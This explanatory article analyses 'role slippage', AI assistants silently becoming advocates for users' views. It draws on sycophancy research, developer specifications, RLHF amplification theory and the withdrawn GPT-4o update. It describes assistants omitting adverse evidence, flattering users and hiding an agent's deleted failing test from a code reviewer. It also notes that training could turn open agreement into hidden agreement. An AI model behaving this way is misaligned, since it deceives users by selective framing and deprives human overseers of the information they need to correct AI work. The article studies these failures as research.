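# Undisclosed drift of AI assistants from neutral adviser to user's advocate

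## What it means for an adviser to become an advocate without saying so

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude questions that have more than one side, such as whether to take a job, whether a law is good, or whether a piece of work is finished. The companies that make these assistants describe them as balanced on such questions. But an assistant that has picked up which answer a user favours can begin to argue for it, choosing facts and wording to suit, while the user still thinks the reply is balanced. This change from adviser to undisclosed advocate is called role slippage. It is harder to catch than an ordinary error because nothing in the reply has to be false.

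### Adviser, advocate and court expert

A neutral adviser and an advocate differ mainly in what they owe the listener about adverse evidence, meaning evidence against the listener's own position. An adviser owes the listener whatever bears on the question, whichever side it helps. For example, a surgeon must mention the complication rate even to a patient who is keen on the operation. An advocate owes a client the best case for one side. Advocates may not lie, but they may leave most of the weaknesses in their case for someone else to find. This works because an opposing lawyer has every reason to find the missing facts, and a judge hears both sides.

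An engineer hired by one party to testify about a collapsed bridge still owes the court an honest opinion, including any findings that hurt that party, and courts have rules to enforce this. So working for someone does not by itself make a person their advocate. An AI assistant is in roughly the same position, since it works for the user and, according to its maker, still owes a full account. But the assistant works outside a courtroom, where the user is both client and judge and no opposing side reads the answer.

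### Three conditions for role slippage

Role slippage requires three conditions to hold together. First, the assistant appears to have a balanced role, either because its maker describes it that way or because the user asked a plain question and saw no sign of a different role. Second, the assistant acts as an advocate by omitting or playing down adverse evidence that an adviser would report. Third, the user gets no indication that the role has changed.

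Suppose a school governor asks an AI assistant whether banning phones in class improves results, and mentions that she has been pushing for a ban. Suppose also that three of the six decent studies on the question found gains and three found no effect. The assistant accurately describes the three that found gains and leaves out the others. She comes away believing that the research supports her, when it is split.

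Any one of three changes would make this case something other than undisclosed advocacy. If she had asked for the strongest possible speech in favour of a ban, the same three studies would meet her request, and she would know that she had not heard the other side. This would be requested advocacy, because the assistant would not be acting as a balanced adviser. If the answer covered all six studies and still concluded that a ban is worth trying, the assistant would be agreeing with her as an adviser. If the answer opened by saying that it gives only the case for a ban and that other studies found no effect, she could discount what follows and ask for the rest. Whether people do discount after such a warning is an empirical question, but she would have the chance.

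An adviser can become an undisclosed advocate without intending to. If a model omits the three null results, the governor is equally misinformed whether or not the model had anything like a plan to persuade.

Several other behaviours resemble undisclosed advocacy but call for different remedies. The most familiar is warmth. An answer can praise the governor's diligence and still report all six studies. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to cut excessively flattering language, removing openers such as "Excellent question!", according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Many users will welcome this, but a curt answer can leave out three of the studies just as easily.

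Role slippage also differs from changing one's mind for good reasons. If the governor produces a seventh study, larger and better than the rest, an adviser should change its assessment, and should change it just as much if an opponent of the ban produces the same study. Role slippage is also different from giving up a correct fact when the user asks "are you sure?" That is a real failure, but it leaves two incompatible answers in the transcript, and anyone with a reference book can tell which one is wrong, whereas role slippage may leave no wrong sentence to find.

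The last concept similar to role slippage is a fixed lean. An assistant that favours phone bans whoever is asking has a bias, perhaps a serious one, but it gives opponents of the ban the same slant as supporters, and the opponents are likely to notice and complain. Role slippage gives each side a slant in its own favour, so an audit that averaged over all users could find no lean at all.

### How this relates to sycophancy

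Researchers call most of this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants rather than to the evidence. Many tests of sycophancy count only cases where the model agrees with a false claim or reverses its answer when challenged, so the governor's answer would pass them.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a broader rule, under which a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. First, there must be a user cue, meaning that the user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or self-image, openly or by implication. Leading questions and claims to expertise both count. Second, there must be an alignment shift, in which the response moves towards that cue, whether by agreeing outright or by proceeding as if the user's premise were true. Third, the shift must damage what Li and colleagues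 call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, calibrated uncertainty and the "completeness of relevant alternatives". Politeness, empathy, genuine agreement and revising an answer in the light of new evidence do not meet the third condition on their own.

In one of their examples of the rule, a student complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply grants that the introduction has strengths, then suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other tells the student that the advisor is probably too cautious and that further revision isn't worth much time. Both replies are friendly and acknowledge the student's view, but only the second is sycophantic, because it expresses unwarranted certainty where it should have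 included a caveat.

The rule fits the conduct involved in role slippage well, because an assistant can break it without saying anything false, sometimes just by leaving out an alternative. Some researchers would rather define sycophancy by factual accuracy, which is easier to measure reproducibly. Li and colleagues reply that an accuracy test can miss a failure to challenge the user's assumptions. That seems right, and the governor's three true studies are an example.

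The rule fits less well in two places. First, it applies regardless of which role the assistant was supposed to play or whether anyone disclosed a change. Read literally, it could condemn the speech the governor asked for, since she gave a cue, the text moved towards it and the alternatives are incomplete, even though nobody was misled. Second, the rule requires a cue from the user, but an assistant can slip into advocacy for someone else. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to push a paid subscription on free users who say they are short of money and need only coding advice and help with emails. An assistant that did so while appearing to give neutral advice would be an undisclosed advocate for the company. An undisclosed advocate for the user is more insidious, because the user has no grievance that would prompt them to check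 the advice.

The rule is also new. Li and colleagues had three annotators apply it to 48 items and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.67 on the final label and 0.72 on damage to epistemic integrity, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. Agreement on cues was probably low because the rule counts so much as a cue, including hints. Omissions are also hard to label, because an annotator reading a single answer has to know the subject to notice that three studies are missing.

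### Stealth issue advocacy

The sycophancy rule leaves out disclosure, which has been central to an older argument about scientists who advise governments. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished the issue advocate, who openly argues for a particular policy, from the honest broker, who sets out the range of available policies and leaves the choice to others. He did not object to open advocacy, which is a normal part of democratic politics. He criticized what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist claims to report only what the science shows while using it to narrow the choice to one preferred policy.

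An assistant's drift into advocacy closely parallels role slippage, but the cause and the audience differ. A stealth advocate in science usually pushes their own cause to an audience that includes its opponents, one of whom eventually reads the report and objects. An assistant that takes the user's side speaks only to the user, who already agrees with it.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 because, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. It drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to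 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reproduces OpenAI's example of the problem. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to federal agencies. The good answer states that the decision limits deference, then gives both the supporters' and the critics' accounts. The bad answer opens by saying that the court's conservative majority has just made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Much of the slant is in the wording of its opening, which a critic of the decision would consider plain fact. OpenAI labels the bad answer "silently biases based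 on implicit context", which fairly describes role slippage.

OpenAI had made the same commitment a year earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), writing that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and should be objective by default, "with the user in control". OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, so the commitment is not a description of their present behaviour.

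Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a comparable document that it calls a constitution. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of a dispute, and asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions by default. It warns against "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid offence. It also considers it deceptive to create a false impression by framing true statements selectively, but it allows Claude to argue one side when a user asks. Both companies therefore promise an assistant that acts as an adviser by default and as an advocate on request.

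### Whether serving the user and staying balanced can conflict

Following a user's intent can conflict with staying objective. Someone who announces a party loyalty may well prefer coverage from that side, as they would in a newspaper, and one might expect a company that puts intent first to supply it. In the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) placed as many instructions as possible in a tier that context alone can override, to avoid paternalism. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, "I'm a committed Democrat" might lift the guideline on balance, but OpenAI applies a stricter standard to objectivity, which only an explicit request can override.

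Passages that thezvi quotes from the current Spec give a reason for an assistant not to become an advocate without saying so. OpenAI rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. An assistant that silently slants its advice toward the user does both, since it pleases the user now and privately guesses that the user wanted to be pleased. If it instead asks the user to request advocacy explicitly, the user only has to write one sentence, and the change of role is no longer hidden.

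An adviser can still properly use personal context. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) includes another example from the Spec, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may draw on priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. An adviser can learn from these priorities what matters to the user, but cannot treat the user's beliefs about facts the same way, since a user's belief that a start-up is financially sound is not evidence that it is.

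In practice, users often express a preference and hint at the verdict they want in the same sentence. When a user says "I really want the start-up job", an adviser should respect the preference while still reporting that the firm has six months of cash left. A person who is trying to decide well usually wants to hear such things, so the conflict between the two duties is smaller than it looks. But some people want reassurance without having asked for it, and the cash figure would annoy them. In these cases the Spec's default favours balance over what the user wants in the moment, and a developer who measures success by user satisfaction will see worse results.

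### Raters, reward models and people who judge AI work

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape it into an assistant, in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by estimating how well raters would like them. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The assistant therefore learns from human approval indirectly, through the reward model, and raters cannot mark an answer down for an omission they cannot see.

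Role slippage is especially harmful when the user is a rater or anyone else whose job is to judge what an AI system has done. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant to review a code change written by an AI agent, remarking that the tests pass and the change looks ready to merge. An adviser would confirm that the tests pass but add that the agent deleted one that had been failing. An assistant that has slipped into advocacy would mention only the passing tests. The engineer would then approve the change, believing that a second reviewer had looked for problems.

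A user who asks about a court ruling and hears only one side may end up with a lopsided opinion, but may still hear the other side elsewhere. An engineer who asks about code may be the last check before it runs. OpenAI asks in the Spec that its models actively support human oversight and correction and make their own actions legible. A supervisor who hears only the evidence for a first impression can still formally refuse, but hasn't been given the reasons to do so. If that supervisor is also a rater, the mistaken approval becomes one of the comparisons used to train the next reward model.

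## How training on human approval rewards taking the user's side

Researchers have long suspected that assistants learn to agree with people because raters approve of agreement, but the early evidence was mixed. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large language models often repeat a user's stated opinion on politics or philosophy. The models did this before any reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

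A bias among raters does not necessarily change a model, because raters also reward accuracy and developers combine many signals. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias does change the model.

### From raters' choices to the reward model

Suppose a user's message conveys a stance, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. A reward model can learn to score agreement above correction only from pairs in which raters compare one answer of each kind.

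Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that P depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. An answer with a one-point advantage wins about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point advantage about 88%. Working backwards, the reward difference that would explain a given P is its log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues average this over all mixed pairs and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic:

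B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

In words, B is the number of extra points that agreement would need, on average, to account for the raters' choices. It is zero if they are indifferent. The corresponding quantity in the reward model is the mean reward gap:

Δ = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

With unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters exactly, B equals Δ, so raters who lean towards agreement produce a reward model that does too. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, a positive B guarantees a positive Δ only when B is large relative to the fitting error.

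Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons while the reward model still scores it lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. Strong reactions against the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild liking for the rest, but an answer that only leaves out three studies is unlikely to provoke such a reaction.

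B measures a preference for whatever stance the prompt conveys, so it can be positive for both sides of the same dispute. Balancing the political views in the data would not remove this preference. Developers could collect equal numbers of comparisons from people who want phones banned in schools and people who don't, and still end up with a reward model that favours agreeing with each group.

### How optimization amplifies the reward

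When developers train the assistant against the reward model, they usually seek high reward but penalize the assistant for moving too far from the model they started with. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a certain prompt, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the optimization pressure. If training works perfectly, the new probability q(y) is:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

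In this idealized picture, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z, the average factor, makes the new probabilities add up to one. So training adds no new answers and only changes how often the assistant gives the ones it already had.

Now let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of agreeing answers changes by exactly:

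change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, calculated here over the starting model's answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than correcting ones, and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. Under weak pressure, the change is roughly β × Cov(A, r) and has the same sign as the mean reward gap Δ.

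In a constructed example, 40% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and agreement earns exactly one extra point. At pressure 1, each agreeing answer has its weight multiplied by e, about 2.72, which gives weights of 1.09 for agreement and 0.60 for correction. Agreement rises to 1.09 / 1.69, or about 64%. At pressure 2, the multiplier is about 7.39 and agreement reaches 83%. The raters behind this reward preferred agreement in only 73% of mixed pairs, so at pressure 2 the model is more one-sided than they were. A much weaker bias has the same effect at higher pressure. Raters who choose agreement 55% of the time create a gap of about 0.2 points, which at pressure 5 raises agreement to about 65%.

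The starting share matters too. If only 1% of the initial answers agree with the user, the full one-point gap at pressure 1 raises that to 2.7%. Factual answers to which the model gives high probability are therefore fairly well protected, but answers can shift much more on questions the model could plausibly answer either way, as is often the case with contested questions.

Stronger pressure doesn't always increase agreement, because the exponential favours rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose agreeing answers still start at 40% and earn one point each, while one in twenty correcting answers is superb and earns three points, and the other correcting answers earn nothing. Agreement then rises to 48% at pressure 1 but falls to 19% at pressure 2. Raters can therefore reverse the drift by strongly rewarding excellent corrections.

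Developers can also apply a reward model without further training by using best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. This changes agreement by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, the selected answer increasingly comes from near the top of the ranking, so agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented there.

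### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. To each factual question, they added either a user's hesitant wrong guess or a challenge to the assistant's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

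The reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user offered a guess, and the larger reward models did no better than the small one. On most prompts, though, the correcting answers scored higher, so the reward models usually favoured the truth on questions with a definite answer.

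The team next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had not been told to agree with users or correct them. Agreement rose with N where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative, as the theory predicts. That model also agreed with users' errors more often after RLHF than before.

These results are weaker evidence than they may look. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers, so the best-of-N test mainly confirms that a gap measured on answers written under instruction also holds for answers a model writes freely. The answers written under the instruction to support the user were also probably warmer and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Part of the measured reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for an encouraging tone.

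### Whether the result covers contested questions

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and all their test questions have known answers. Role slippage often concerns contested questions like the phone ban, so the 30 to 40% figure may not apply to it.

The covariance result applies to omissions because it holds for any measurable feature of an answer. Let A be 1 when an answer omits adverse evidence and 0 when it reports it. Training will make omission more common if answers with omissions tend to receive higher rewards. Whether they do is an empirical question, and there are plausible reasons either way. Raters often miss omissions, so the main force that favoured correction in the experiments is weaker here. But an answer that covers all six studies may look more thorough, and raters may reward that.

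The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is harder to transfer. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false stance. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers, e^(β r), for agreeing and correcting answers, and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the constructed example, the penalty is one point at any pressure, which cancels the bonus and returns agreement to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models meeting this condition, the one trained with the penalty stays closest to the model ordinary training would have produced. They did not train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

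The penalty requires a detector that can recognize agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues concede that users and models often convey a stance implicitly or through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. This is a serious problem for role slippage because, if the detector catches "you're right" but misses a one-sided choice of studies, training could replace open agreement with hidden agreement.

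Developers also have no obvious behavior to penalize when a question is contested. An assistant should sometimes agree with a user about phone bans, so penalizing all agreement would make it contrary. Developers would need to penalize the omission, or the difference between the answers that supporters and opponents of a ban receive.

### Who rates the answers, and what they prefer

Raters might favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues argue that the second tendency should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that rater always shares the user's belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that such "author-coupled" ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from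 independent people. A direct test would collect ratings of the same answers from the people who wrote the prompts and from strangers, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the reward gaps.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, which give a rough idea of what raters prefer. In HH-RLHF, published by Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between answers from different models. In Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers.

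An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and counted omitting relevant concerns as a form of validation. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one, how often it was less validating, and the difference. The last two columns give that difference for contested claims only.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap | Gap on contested factual claims | Gap on contested moral claims |
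|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +9.8 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +7.8 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +1.1 | +3.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim is correct. Preferred answers were only 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, which weakens the claim that people reward flattery regardless of the facts. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, equivalent to roughly a third of a point of reward. In the constructed example, a gap of that size at pressure 1 would raise agreement from 40% to just under half.

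On contested claims, however, the gap in favor of validating answers is positive in all three datasets, and for moral questions in Chatbot Arena it is more than twice the overall average. It also grows when users signal that they don't want to hear disagreement, reaching about 19 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This preference is what one would expect if human approval encourages role slippage. But among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap on contested factual claims was −4.4. The measurements are also noisy. Three AI graders agreed only poorly to moderately on which answer in a pair was more validating, although all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset.

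These results don't establish the author-coupling conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, but the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of the user. The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who did the rating.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings on a very large scale from the same people who asked the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it had trained partly on this feedback. It finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy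 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. According to the company, the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It combined the new reward signal from user feedback with other changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, meaning what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

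This fits the theory well. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, a developer can make it favour agreement by adding a signal that rewards agreement or by reducing the weight of one that discourages it. OpenAI says it did both, but it has not published experiments that separate the effects of the changes, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but it did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns. In effect, the company chose among models using the same kind of approval it had used to train this one, much as best-of-N selection uses a reward model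 to choose among answers. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

The company reversed the update within days, partly because the behaviour was easy to notice. A model that had learned only to omit inconvenient studies might have earned the same favourable ratings without making anyone suspicious.

### Causes other than human feedback

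Human approval is only one possible source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: pretraining on general text, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and then training on preferences. The team ran three sycophancy tests on each model, covering abandoned correct answers, agreement with opinions, and personal advice.

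By the end of fine-tuning, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. On the advice test, for example, SmolLM3 went from 41% after pretraining to 77% after fine-tuning, then fell to 74% after preference training. Another model, OLMo 3, had its largest increase in agreement with opinions after preference training, during a stage that rewarded it for verifiably correct solutions.

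These results don't contradict the amplification theory, which predicts that agreement will rise if a certain condition holds and fall if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues found some support for the theory's premise. In the preference data for all three models, preferred answers showed more of an internal activity pattern that they had linked to sycophancy than rejected answers did. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from fine-tuning. Human preferences may still have influenced the fine-tuning data, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of it.

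Yao and colleagues suggest that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. In 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they measured how a user's claim changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model deferred to a claim in the prompt to some extent. Giving up a correct answer after a bare "are you sure?" was mostly absent until fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in one family of models. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models gave way readily, but they challenged the models with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations. Neither study measured whether models left out evidence against the user's side in longer answers.

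Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which might avoid raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the rules can contain the same bias. They asked an AI model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

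Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model against criteria that emphasized 20 such values, and against opposite criteria that played each value down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasized and 36.9% with them played down. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, as the theory would predict. They had chosen these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random produced effects in both directions.

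Even with a perfect detector, the agreement penalty would only stop preference training from adding to the agreement already present in the starting model. Much of the agreement arises before preference training, and most of it does if the models that Yang and colleagues studied are typical.

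## What in a conversation moves the assistant, and whether an assigned role holds it

Training can incline an assistant to take the user's side, but the assistant can only do so if something in the conversation indicates that side. Users may state an opinion, describe themselves, let the assistant store facts about them, or keep objecting until it gives way. A model that resists one of these cues may respond strongly to another.

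### Stated opinions and identity labels

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of opinion and identity. For the study, a language model wrote 450 American policy dilemmas, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and a short factual event for each dilemma with evidence for both sides. In one event, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-wage workers' hourly earnings then rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses report moving operations to cheaper areas nearby.

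Thirteen models commented on each event under four conditions. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the event. The opinion condition added a first-person argument for one side that gave no clue to the writer's identity. The identity condition instead described the user as a member of one of nine groups of American voters, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The fourth condition combined the opinion and the identity. Each event was the same in all four conditions, so any change in the answer came from what the prompt revealed about the user.

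Three language models, two of them among the thirteen being tested, judged the answers. They scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and voted on whether it showed particular kinds of bias, including selection bias (omitting one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's) and structural bias (ignoring trade-offs and treating one position as the only defensible one). The judges were also given the event, so they could identify what an answer had left out.

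| What the model knew about the user | Answers with selection bias | Answers with structural bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Identity only | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion only | 28% | 38% |
| Identity and opinion | 39% | 49% |

A stated opinion tripled the rate at which models left out one side's evidence. An identity label had a little over half the effect of a stated opinion on both kinds of bias, but it shifted the stance of all 13 models towards the view they associated with the group. Fu and colleagues conclude that slant caused by identity is harder to detect, because the answer often looks balanced and the user hasn't stated a preference that might put them on guard.

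The models most affected by a user's identity tended to be the least affected by the user's stated opinions. Fu and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap between a model's average score after right-leaning cues and its average score after left-leaning ones. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 10.3 points for opinions and 4.6 for identities. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it was −5.2 points for opinions, meaning the model moved against the user's stated opinion, and 15.8 for identities. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two susceptibilities was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Thirteen models are too few to fix the ranking precisely, but anyone who tested only stated opinions would clearly have misjudged Kimi.

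Kimi may have been supplying the side that the user had left out, which is part of an adviser's job. But the judges found that its answers leaned against the user's view overall, whichever side the user was on.

When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts and close to the larger of the two. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right, toward the group's usual view and away from the one the user had just expressed. The judges agreed with one another less in this condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

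The experiment differs from a request for neutral advice in some ways. The models were asked for "an opinion", so they weren't presenting themselves as balanced, although their opinions on identical facts still shouldn't have depended on who was asking. They were also told not to mention the user's persona or social category, which stopped them from disclosing one reason for the slant. The first-person arguments repeated only one side's facts from the event, so some of the increase in selection bias may have come from models echoing the most prominent facts in the prompt, whoever had put them there.

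### Stored memory and real conversations

Outside the laboratory, an assistant usually infers what its user is like from earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), at MIT and Penn State, studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 college students in the United States asked the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI model, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models new questions, with and without each student's chat history.

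The first test used ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An AI judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user was at fault. In some runs, each model received the student's whole conversation history. In others, it received only a memory profile, a short summary of the user that a model had extracted from that history.

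| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

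In three of the models, the short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it summarized, even though it contained less information. The prompt that introduced the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than anything the model learned about the student. Even unrelated conversations, which revealed nothing about the user, made three of the models 5 to 15 points more agreeable.

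The second test comes closer to measuring role slippage. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Adding a student's history did not reliably change the ratings on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the history, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than when it could infer nothing. The students had asked for an explanation, not agreement, and an assistant can slant an explanation just by choosing which policy to describe.

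Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* slightly overstates what the study found. Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without conversation history, but did not track how agreement grew over the two weeks. They also built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test commercial chatbots' memory features directly.

### User profiles in advice and in debate

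The effect of a user profile may depend on what the assistant is doing for the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on five datasets covering personal advice, moral judgement, debate, long-term goals, and law and philosophy questions with known answers. To each prompt they added a profile of one of 500 fictional users with random ages, jobs and personalities, without saying how to use it. In most tests, an AI judge compared each answer with one written without a profile and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. If the judge chose the answer written with a profile 50% of the time, that would mean the profile made no difference.

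On 250 requests for personal advice, the answer written with a profile of the user was more emotionally validating than the one written without it 66% of the time, and more tentative 70% of the time. But it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time, so models given a profile challenged that framing more often. For example, an assistant told that a user is anxious and conscientious might suggest that the problem lies less in the job than in a habit of taking on other people's work.

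In the debates, each model first argued for an assigned position, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. About 70% of the time, the reply written with a user profile was more open to the user's position than the reply written without one. In a follow-up with one model, a sentence or two of demographic facts produced this effect, but a passage on Washington, D.C., roughly as long as a full profile, did not. Kelley and Riedl conclude that a profile strengthens whatever the role already calls for. A model acting as an adviser uses it to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses it to find common ground.

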